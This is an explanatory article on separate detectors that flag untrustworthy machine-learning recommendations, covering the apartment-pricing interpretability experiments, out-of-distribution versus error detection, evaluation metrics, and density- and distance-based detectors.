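# Separate detectors for AI recommendations that should not be trusted

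## The proposal and the parts of a detector

Machine-learning models now make recommendations in medicine, lending, hiring and bail, and in smaller matters such as which film to watch. These models normally return an answer for every case, including cases where their answers are unreliable. One remedy is to add a second model, used only to flag cases where the first should not be trusted because the case is unusual, the recommendation is probably wrong, or too little past data supports it. Researchers study versions of this problem under many names, including outlier detection, out-of-distribution detection and learning with a reject option.

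In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues proposed such a detector after experiments in which people priced apartments with a model's help.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

One of the apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model was a linear regression on sales from the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015, and its simpler version fits on one line:

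price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula gives a price of $1,516,000 for this 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. The formula is a decent rule of thumb and accounts for 82% of the variance in sale prices. But it has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so a third bathroom adds $350,000 whether or not the apartment has room for it.

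The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price. They also used a real apartment that is odd in the same way, but less so. It has one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula gives it a price of $1.19 million. It sold for $649,000, judging by the error listed in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper.

In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some saw a "clear" model, with its coefficients on the screen, and others saw a "black box", which displayed only the apartment's features and the predicted price. Each kind of model used either two features or eight, and a fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, each person with a model went through twelve new ones, ending with the two odd apartments. For each new apartment, they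 guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who could read the coefficients had more trouble catching the error, contrary to what the researchers expected. On the three-bathroom apartment, the two groups with a clear model gave average estimates of $1.38 million and $1.48 million, close to the model's figure, while the black-box groups averaged $1.25 million and $1.36 million. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ detectably in how far they moved from the model's figure, though those with a clear model ended up further from the actual sale price.

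The best argument for a detector comes from the group without a model. On the ten ordinary apartments, these people were off by $331,000 on average, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for people who had a model. (People with a model would have done even better by copying its prediction.) But on the two-bathroom apartment, people without a model came closer to the sale price. Relying on the model's prediction therefore helped with the ordinary apartments but hurt with the unusual one. A general warning to trust the model less would remove the benefit along with the harm, so people need to know which kind of case they are judging.

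### From the second experiment to the warning message

A second experiment used 750 new participants and cut prices to a tenth to match typical American ones. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices did not explain the first experiment's findings.

The third experiment, with 1,000 recruits, changed the order of events. People first priced all twelve apartments on their own, and only then met the model and revised their estimates. This let the researchers compute the "weight of advice", a standard measure in research on advice-taking:

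weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the model, and 1 means that the person adopted its prediction. On ordinary apartments, people gave the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model weights that did not differ detectably. They also did not follow the same predictions more closely when these were labeled "Human Expert". However, seeing the coefficients no longer put people at a disadvantage on the odd apartments.

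The researchers suggested two possible reasons. First, a screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they overlook its odd mix of rooms. Someone who has already priced the apartment unaided has at least looked at it. Second, people may have anchored on their guess of the model's output, which was still in view when they gave their final estimate in the first two experiments. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed that output well, so they had a high number in front of them. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower.

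The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and tested the attention explanation directly. Its 800 participants saw the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box, with or without a message on the odd apartments. The message, in red, began "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", and its second line was a request to take this into consideration. Each person saw two odd apartments with an ordinary one between them. One was the three-bathroom apartment from before, and the other was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

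| Apartment | Model's price | Clear, no message | Black box, no message | Clear, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.516M | $1.43M | $1.32M | $1.27M | $1.27M |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.14M | $1.03M | $0.92M | $0.89M | $0.84M |

*Average estimates in the fourth experiment of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Participants saw the model's price rounded to the nearest $100,000.*

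The message moved estimates further below the model's price for both apartments (p < 0.001 in each case). Without it, people with the clear model again corrected less than people with the black box. The message closed this gap completely for the larger apartment and shrank it from about $110,000 to about $50,000 for the smaller one. The remaining gap was no longer significant (p = 0.10) and could be chance or a smaller effect that the experiment could not confirm.

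In this experiment, "corrected" means only that an estimate moved away from a number that was almost certainly too high. Neither apartment had a sale price, so nobody can check whether $1.27 million is about right. What happened to the real two-bathroom apartment suggests it is still far too high.

The larger caveat is that the researchers placed the messages by hand. They knew which apartments needed one because they had read the coefficients and designed the apartments to exploit the price of a bathroom. Both bad cases had a message and the ordinary apartment between them had none, so participants never encountered a mistaken or missing warning. The messages also named the odd features, which a bare alarm would not do. The experiment therefore tested a flawless detector with a good explanation attached, on laypeople in one short task. How people respond to warnings that are sometimes wrong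 is a question for later experiments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make the proposal in two sentences of their paper's discussion. They write that, when technically possible, it may help to alert people that a case may be an outlier, and that "training an auxiliary model to detect such data points" could achieve this. They list the idea among suggestions for future research and did not build or test such a model. The difficult part is detecting outliers, which the researchers identified by inspection, among cases that nobody has looked at yet, and often with a model whose coefficients nobody can read.

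### The working parts

The **recommender** is the model whose predictions, answers or proposed actions people or other systems act on. In the apartment study, it is the price formula. The **detector** is a separately trained model or rule that identifies cases where the recommender should not be trusted.

Most detectors work in two steps. For each case *x*, the detector computes a **score** *s(x)*, with higher values for more suspicious cases. A detector fitted to past sales might score an apartment by how unusual its mix of rooms is. The detector then raises a **flag** if *s(x)* exceeds a **threshold** *t*. Developers commonly choose *t* by running the detector on a **calibration set**, a batch of normal cases held back from training. If 50 out of 1,000 such cases score above *t*, the detector should flag about 5% of normal cases in use, as long as future normal cases resemble those in the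 calibration set.

A flag has no effect until someone decides what should happen next. It can warn a person and leave the recommendation in place, as the red message did. The system can also **abstain**, which means withholding the recommendation, or **defer**, which means passing the case to a person or another system. A needless warning takes a moment of someone's attention, while a needless deferral takes up an expert's time, so a threshold that suits warnings may be a bad choice for deferrals.

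The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) covers a strict version of this arrangement under the name "separated rejector". The detector filters cases before they reach the recommender, and a case that fails the filter never receives a prediction. This design works with any recommender, developers can add it to one already in service, and anyone can tell why a prediction did or did not appear. The survey also notes that a filter with access only to the case and the training data can measure only how similar the case is to that data, so in practice this design serves almost solely to reject unfamiliar cases. To detect whether a particular recommendation is wrong, a detector needs more information, such as the recommendation itself or a record of the recommender's past errors, and relying on that information removes some of its independence from the recommender.

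### Outliers and out-of-distribution cases

Research on unusual cases has no settled vocabulary. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list five closely related problems: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and outlier detection. They say that these developed in isolation and that subtle differences in their definitions often confuse readers and practitioners.

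Authors who distinguish the terms often do so by where a case comes from. Suppose the normal cases are pictures of horses. Under the definitions in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a zebra is an anomaly, because it comes from another distribution; a new breed of horse is a novelty; and a very odd horse is an outlier, because it is a rare member of the normal distribution. The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) makes a similar three-way distinction. Other authors use these terms interchangeably.

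An **outlier** is a case unlike most others. An **out-of-distribution (OOD)** case is one drawn from a different source or population than the recommender's training data. The two often coincide, but either can occur alone. The two-bathroom apartment came from the same sales records as all the others, so it is an outlier but not OOD. A plain one-bedroom apartment in Chicago would be OOD for a Manhattan price model, but its room count and floor area might be ordinary, so a detector that received only those figures would have little basis for flagging it.

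Neither word means "wrong". One of the ordinary apartments in the first experiment had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet. The two-feature formula put its price at $1.97 million, which was $560,000 too low according to the appendix to the earlier version. That error is slightly larger in dollars than the one on the odd two-bathroom apartment, and nothing about the layout would have revealed it.

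### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A detector can fail in two ways. A **miss** is a case it should have flagged but didn't, and a **false alarm** is a case it flagged unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Results at a single threshold describe only part of a detector's performance, so researchers usually report a number that covers all thresholds. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under a plot of the share of bad cases caught against the share of normal cases flagged, at every threshold from strict to lax. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) explains it more simply for OOD detection, as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The same explanation works for any kind of case that should be flagged. For example, suppose three bad cases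 score 9, 7 and 3, and four normal ones score 8, 4, 2 and 1. The bad case scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of one bad and one normal case, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too optimistic when they are very rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones (again, illustrative figures). If normal cases outnumber bad ones by a hundred to one, about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, but the AUROC is the same as it would be if the two were equally common.

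The other common measure is the **false-alarm rate at 95% detection**, which is the share of normal cases that a detector flags when its threshold is set just low enough to catch 95% of the cases it should flag. A lower rate is better. A detector whose scores carry no information has to flag about 95% of all cases to reach that target, so its false-alarm rate is about 0.95, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, states.

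Papers usually report this number as "FPR95", the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but they differ on which class is "positive". In *OOD-RL-Bench* and the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), the abnormal cases are the positives, so FPR95 is the false-alarm rate just described. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential paper, the normal cases are the positives. FPR95 is then the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning the share of OOD cases the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal cases.

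Both conventions are still in use. *What Information Matters?*, a paper on graph data, uses FPR95 to count normal cases mistaken for OOD. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), a paper on networks of linked texts that came out nine months earlier, uses it to count OOD cases mistaken for normal.

The difference can be large. A detector might catch 60% of OOD cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, but have to flag 20% of normal cases to catch 95% of OOD cases. Its FPR95 is 20% if OOD cases are the positive class and 40% if normal cases are. AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, because swapping the two classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged. The area under the precision-recall curve, which some authors prefer when bad cases are rare, does depend on it, which is why *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) instructs readers to state the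 positive class.

The measures, including AUROC, are also ambiguous because they are used both for OOD detection and for detecting a classifier's mistakes. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports both. In its OOD detection test, the normal cases are those from the training distribution, while in its mistake detection test they are those the classifier got right. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 for OOD detection may do much worse at detecting mistakes.

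## Unfamiliar cases and wrong recommendations are different targets

Anyone who builds a detector must first decide whether it should flag cases unlike the recommender's training data or cases the recommender gets wrong. The two groups overlap, because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar cases, but many cases belong to only one.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears. A classifier is a recommender that picks a label from a fixed list. Suppose the training photos include chimpanzees and brown bears but no gibbons.

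| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A chimpanzee labeled "ape" | A brown bear, seen from behind, labeled "ape" |
| **Unfamiliar** | A gibbon labeled "ape" | A meerkat labeled "bear" |

A novelty detector should flag the gibbon and the meerkat. An error detector should flag the brown bear and the meerkat.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are familiar and the recommender gets 45 of them wrong. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it gets 40 of those wrong. A perfect novelty detector would flag the 100 unfamiliar cases, so it would catch 40 of the 85 errors but also stop 60 correct recommendations.

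Unfamiliarity is a good warning sign here, since the error rate is 40% on unfamiliar cases and 5% on familiar ones. But familiar cases are nine times as common, so they account for 45 of the 85 errors. Improving the novelty detector wouldn't catch those 45, because it already identifies unfamiliar cases perfectly. A perfect error detector would flag all 85 errors and no correct recommendations.

### What a perfect novelty detector lets through

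Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety monitors should detect a model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of cases it gets right, and call detecting all other cases "out-of-model-scope detection". Scope depends on the particular model, so retraining the recommender changes which cases a detector should flag. By contrast, whether a case is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data.

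They also argue that OOD is too vague a target. In one demonstration, they brightened photos from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38% as the brightness rose. No step in this series is the obvious point at which the photos become OOD, whereas anyone with the correct labels can count the errors at every step. (At the far end, even the label becomes debatable, because a dog may be too washed out to recognize.)

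In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections as the familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They tested each pairing on two neural networks, for a total of 54 tests.

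The researchers knew which images were out-of-distribution (OOD), so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the classifier errors it would catch. When the OOD images showed new kinds of object, every image the detector flagged was an error, because none of the classifier's labels could be right. Even so, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of all errors, because it missed those on familiar images. It caught a smaller share for altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. The researchers conclude that very good results at OOD detection can give a false impression of safety.

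The 93% figure also depends on how many OOD images a test contains. Suppose a classifier makes 600 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If it includes only 1,000, the same detector catches 1,000 of 1,600, or 63%. OOD detection would therefore help much less in a system that rarely receives images of new objects than it does in these tests.

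Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that their rankings changed with the target. One of them, Outside-the-Box, flags cases whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much on OOD detection. When the researchers fitted it only to training images that the classifier got right, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

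Later work on safety monitoring has adopted this view. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. When the recommendation is a number, however, "error" has to be defined first. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that a model that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so someone must choose how large an error counts as a failure. The same is true of a model that predicts apartment prices.

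### The recommender's own confidence

Most classifiers use a function called softmax to give each label a probability, and the highest probability serves as the classifier's confidence in its answer. Flagging low-confidence answers requires no second model, so a separate detector is worth adding only if it does better than this.

Jaeger and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They objected that researchers justify OOD detection by the need to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether their methods can tell which dataset an image came from. Jaeger's team instead tested methods from several fields on the same task, catching failures. The test images included familiar ones, corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes (like the gibbon) and entirely new classes (like the meerkat).

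The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among unflagged cases, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. None of the published methods beat simple softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. On familiar photos from wildlife cameras, for example, the average error rate was 8.6% with softmax confidence and 18.8% with Mahalanobis distance, an OOD score based on how far a case's features lie from those of the training data.

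Out-of-distribution (OOD) methods did best on images very different from those in the original task. When a classifier of house numbers also received photos of animals and vehicles, Mahalanobis distance had a small advantage, at 4.9% against 5.3%. The advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes resembled the old ones.

Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence because of rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, so a detector cannot rank them. When Jaeger and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic, the AUROC for detecting one classifier's errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

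Newer comparisons agree that simple scores are hard to beat at detecting errors on familiar cases. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that simple probability scores dominated error detection in both of the network families they tested, but the best OOD detector varied with the network and with how far the new images were from the training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple ones at detecting failures in careful evaluations. It also cites a benchmark on medical images from changed sources, in which no single score was best throughout.

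### Combining the two targets

A builder can also aim to flag both unfamiliar cases and familiar cases that the recommender gets wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022) showed in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that a detector that is better at spotting out-of-distribution cases can be worse at this joint task.

One example is the energy score, which uses a classifier's raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. On a classifier with 200 image classes, energy beat softmax confidence at separating out-of-distribution (OOD) images from familiar ones. But it was no better at separating OOD images from familiar images that the classifier labeled correctly. Its advantage came from giving more normal scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, which improves results on an OOD test. Energy was worse at telling these errors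 from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.90 for softmax confidence.

Xia and Bouganis therefore kept softmax confidence and adjusted it with a separate measure of familiarity. Their rule is called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). With their suggested settings, and with the sign reversed so that higher means more suspicious, it is:

suspicion = (1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−3 − z))

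Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the case's familiarity score exceeds the average for familiar data. A case with 90% confidence and average familiarity (*z* = 0) has a suspicion of about 0.105, almost the same as without the adjustment. If its familiarity is six standard deviations below average (*z* = −6), its suspicion is about 2.1.

In tests on nine out-of-distribution (OOD) image sets, one version of SIRC reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 43% to 35%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers. It remained almost as good at spotting errors on familiar images.

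But SIRC multiplies its two parts, so a case with 100% confidence gets a suspicion of zero however strange it is. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for the joint task and found that it adds the two parts. It flags a case when:

(1 − a − b) × (chance of error) + b × (OOD density ÷ familiar density) > a

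The constant *a* is the penalty for stopping a familiar case, and *b* is the penalty for accepting an OOD one. The chance of error is conditional on the case being familiar, and the ratio of densities compares how common such cases are in the two sources. Only the chance of error matters if *b* is zero, and only the ratio matters if *a* and *b* add up to 1.

If both costs are 0.1, a case with a 1% chance of error that is three times as common in OOD data as in familiar data scores 0.008 + 0.3 = 0.308, so the rule flags it despite the high confidence. A case with a 5% chance of error that is five times as common in familiar data as in OOD data scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 and passes.

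Confidence alone cannot identify unfamiliar cases. Suppose a classifier has labels only for apes and bears, and a blurry photo has a 90% chance of showing a meerkat, a 9% chance of showing an ape and a 1% chance of showing a bear. The classifier must divide all the probability between "ape" and "bear", so it would ideally assign 90% confidence to "ape".

The optimal rule depends on the OOD density, which nobody knows in advance. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the ratio with existing familiarity scores, and the results depended heavily on which score they used. They measured the average penalty for accepted errors, counting an OOD case three times as heavily as a familiar error. With house numbers as the OOD images, one version lowered a classifier's penalty from 0.32 with softmax confidence to 0.20. With images of textures, the same version raised it from 0.35 to 0.46. On the larger ImageNet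 collection, a version with a different familiarity score did worse than softmax confidence on all eight OOD sets.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) retested both combined rules on ImageNet with another network, and both did slightly worse than softmax confidence. They propose setting a separate threshold for each score and accepting an answer only if it passes both. When they added Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence in this way, the average error rate among accepted cases fell from 9.8% to 7.7% for OOD images very different from the training data. For OOD images that resembled the training data, it fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%.

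These gains are optimistic because the measure uses the best pair of thresholds in hindsight. Two thresholds can never score worse than one under this measure, since one can always be set to flag nothing. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on one kind of OOD image and applied them to another. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system accepts correct answers and rejects the rest. Two thresholds scored 0.26 and the better single threshold scored 0.25, compared with 0.32 and 0.30 when chosen in hindsight. Two thresholds still helped, but choosing them on a different kind of image lowered F1 by more than adding the second threshold raised it.

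### Reasons to flag novelty anyway

Even when the purpose is to stop wrong recommendations, the main argument for flagging a gibbon that the classifier labels correctly is that nobody can measure the error rate on unfamiliar cases in advance. In the count of 1,000 cases, a builder could estimate the 5% error rate on familiar cases from held-out data. The 40% rate on unfamiliar cases becomes known only after they arrive and someone checks them, and the next unfamiliar source might have a rate of 10% or 90%.

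Guérin and colleagues recommend testing detectors directly on errors because researchers can easily count errors in labeled data. This is sound advice for comparing detectors in a laboratory, but the result applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar case in the test, and a deployed system may receive other kinds.

A correct answer on an unfamiliar case may also be luck. A classifier with two equally common labels gets about half of its answers right by guessing. It might also label the gibbon "ape" because of the trees behind it and then fail on a gibbon in a zoo, so its correct answer on the first is little reason to trust its answer on the second.

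*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. It proposes discarding a prediction when the model's internal representation lacks the features its predictions normally rely on, even if the image looks valid and confidence is high. It calls such cases "out-of-model-scope", which is confusing because the prediction may still be right.

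Detecting novelty can also give an earlier warning when a system acts in several steps. In the robot experiments of *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), a novelty detector, which flags unfamiliar states, and a failure detector worked better together than either did alone. The researchers suggest that the novelty detector caught unfamiliar situations that had not yet led to failure but could, while the failure detector caught subtle problems in familiar situations.

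Novelty is hard to detect because uncertainty and distance from the training data are not the same as being out-of-distribution, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Flagging novel cases also stops correct recommendations, 60 of them in the illustrative count. Stopping them is easier to justify when a wrong recommendation could crash an aircraft than when it could suggest a film the viewer dislikes.

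## Detectors fitted to normal cases only

Developers usually have plenty of normal cases and few examples of the unusual ones they want to flag. They can still build a detector by fitting it to the normal cases and having it flag any case that fits badly. Some of these detectors model only the inputs, while others compute their scores from the recommender's outputs or internal features.

### Ordinary numbers in a rare combination

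A detector that checked each feature separately would not flag the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Suppose apartments in the training data average 2 bedrooms, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.5 bathrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One bedroom is then one standard deviation below average and two bathrooms is one above, so both numbers are common. But apartments with more bedrooms tend to have more bathrooms, here with a correlation of 0.8, so one bedroom with two bathrooms is a rare combination.

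The **Mahalanobis distance** takes this into account. It measures how far a case lies from the average, given the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. For two features it is:

squared distance = (u² − 2ruv + v²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here *u* and *v* are the numbers of standard deviations by which the features exceed their averages, and *r* is their correlation. For the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, *u* is −1 and *v* is 1, so the squared distance is (1 + 1.6 + 1) ÷ 0.36 = 10. For an apartment with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, *u* and *v* are both 1, so the squared distance is (1 − 1.6 + 1) ÷ 0.36 = 1.1. The two apartments are equally far from average on each feature taken separately.

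If the features followed a normal distribution, only 0.7% of apartments would lie at least as far out as the first, compared with 57% for the second. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have its threshold at a squared distance of 9.2 and would flag the first apartment. (Room counts are whole numbers and only roughly normal, so it is safer to set the threshold with a calibration set.)

With more features, the formula uses their averages *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together:

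squared distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This method describes the normal cases as a single oval cloud, which can be badly wrong. If the data mixed studios with large townhouses, the center of the cloud might be a layout that almost no home has.

### Random cuts, boundaries and reconstructions

Isolation forests, one-class classifiers and autoencoders can all learn more complicated shapes.

An **isolation forest** is a collection of trees made of random cuts. To grow a tree, the algorithm takes a small sample of the normal cases, picks a feature at random and splits its range at a random point. It repeats this within each part until every case is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual cases tend to end up alone early. One cut between one and two bedrooms, and another between one and two bathrooms, can be enough to isolate the odd apartment, while a common layout still shares its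 part with many others. The score is:

s = 2^(−h/c)

where *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the case and *c* is the average for a sample of that size. For samples of 256 cases, *c* is about 10.2. A case that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71.

A **one-class classifier** learns a boundary around most of the normal cases. A well-known version, the one-class support vector machine, adds up a case's similarities to selected training cases *xᵢ* and subtracts the total from a constant:

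s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

A positive score means that the case lies outside the boundary. Training determines the weights *αᵢ* and the constant *ρ*. The developer chooses *γ*, which controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a limit on the share of training cases left outside the boundary. If *γ* is too high, the boundary fits so tightly around individual training cases that the detector flags almost every new one. If *γ* is too low, the boundary is so loose that the detector misses odd combinations of values. It is hard to choose a value between these extremes using normal cases alone.

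An **autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Developers train it to reconstruct normal cases accurately and use the reconstruction error as the score. In the apartment example, a simple linear autoencoder limited to one number would store overall size, because bedrooms and bathrooms rise together. It would reconstruct the apartment with three bedrooms and two bathrooms exactly. It would reconstruct the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms as an average apartment, off by one standard deviation on each feature, for a squared error of 2.

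But the same autoencoder would perfectly reconstruct a home with eight bedrooms and 4.5 bathrooms. Both numbers are six standard deviations above average, so the home fits the pattern even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is 40. A low reconstruction error shows only that the network can compress a case, which networks can often do even for cases unlike any in their training data.

Much larger models have a similar weakness. In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that works by removing noise, which had been trained on ImageNet photographs. They added noise to close-up images of textures, which were not part of its training, and the model often restored them accurately.

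### Foreign images that look more likely than the training data

A **density model** estimates the density *p(x)*, which is how concentrated the normal cases are around a point *x*. The detector flags a case if its density is low. If the model is a Gaussian distribution, this is equivalent to flagging cases with a large Mahalanobis distance, because the log density falls by half the squared distance. Deep neural networks can estimate densities for data as complicated as photographs, and for years researchers expected them to make good detectors.

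Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that detectors fitted to normal cases only can fail completely. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photos of house numbers (SVHN). They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the density of a typical house-number image was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photo.

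The effect also appeared with other image collections and models. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other kinds of density model behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. In the reverse direction, however, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

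Even a perfect model of the normal cases can assign higher log densities, on average, to cases from another source. Suppose there is one feature, the normal cases follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model matches that distribution exactly. Its log density is a constant minus x²/2, so the average for normal cases is the constant minus 0.5. If the foreign cases have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, their average is higher, at the constant minus 0.125, because they cluster more tightly around the model's peak.

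Nalisnick and colleagues made the same argument for images, with an approximation that applies when both sources have about the same average:

foreign log density − normal log density ≈ ½ × curvature × (foreign variance − normal variance)

The curvature is negative around a peak, so images from another source get a higher density than the training images if they have a similar average but vary less. The house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and vary less. Summed over all pixels, their variances in the three color channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

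The approximation strictly applies only to a simplified version of Glow, but it predicts the failure for that version whatever the model's trained settings. It also predicts that making images grayer will raise their density by reducing their variance. When the researchers tried this on both collections, the density rose. Images of a single flat color had the highest densities, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

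### Repairs by typicality and by likelihood ratios

With many features, the cases of highest density may almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but it has almost no chance of occurring because nearly all sequences that do occur have about 600 heads. Similarly, in a normal distribution with 3,072 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all cases lie about √3,072, or 55, away from it.

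Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Their score for a batch of cases is:

| average of −log p(x) in the batch − average of −log p(x) in the training data |

The test's threshold comes from scoring many batches drawn from held-out normal cases. The table shows the share of foreign batches that the test flagged when Glow was the density model.

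| Training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

*Results from Nalisnick and colleagues. The test flagged about 1% to 2% of normal batches.*

The test fixes the original failure, but mostly for batches. A recommender often receives one case at a time, and a batch of ten is useful only if all ten cases come from the same source. A flag on a mixed batch would not show which case was odd. Even with batches of 150 images, the test flagged only about 20% of those from CIFAR-100 after training on CIFAR-10, a closely related collection. With a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photos had almost the same range of densities as new photos of faces,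 so no density threshold could have separated them.

Li and colleagues object that the choice of what counts as typical is arbitrary. A case at the exact center of the 3,072-feature distribution is very atypical in its distance from the center, which is 0 instead of about 55, but typical in the average of its features, which is close to 0 for nearly every case. Density also depends on the scale used for each feature. Replacing floor area with its logarithm can change which of two apartments has the higher density.

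Another repair is to compare two densities. A novelty detector needs the ratio of a case's density in the foreign source to its density in the normal source. This ratio also appears in the rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived for the joint task. Li and colleagues show with a small example that even a perfect model of the normal cases does not provide this ratio.

Suppose normal cases have a mean of 0 and foreign cases a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal cases assigns −2 and 2 the same density, so they count as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly normal. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that fits the normal cases badly, centered far below zero, would reach 0.92, because its density falls steadily as the value rises, which ranks the cases as well as possible.

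A likelihood-ratio detector needs a substitute for the density of foreign cases, which is unknown. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Ren and colleagues did this in 2019 by training a second density model on altered copies of the normal images, so that it captured general background statistics. A case's density under the main model, divided by its density under the background model, should depend less on features that most images share, such as flat areas of color. But the result depends on how well the altered copies represent the foreign cases the detector will actually receive. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the second distribution may be difficult to specify at all for many uses.

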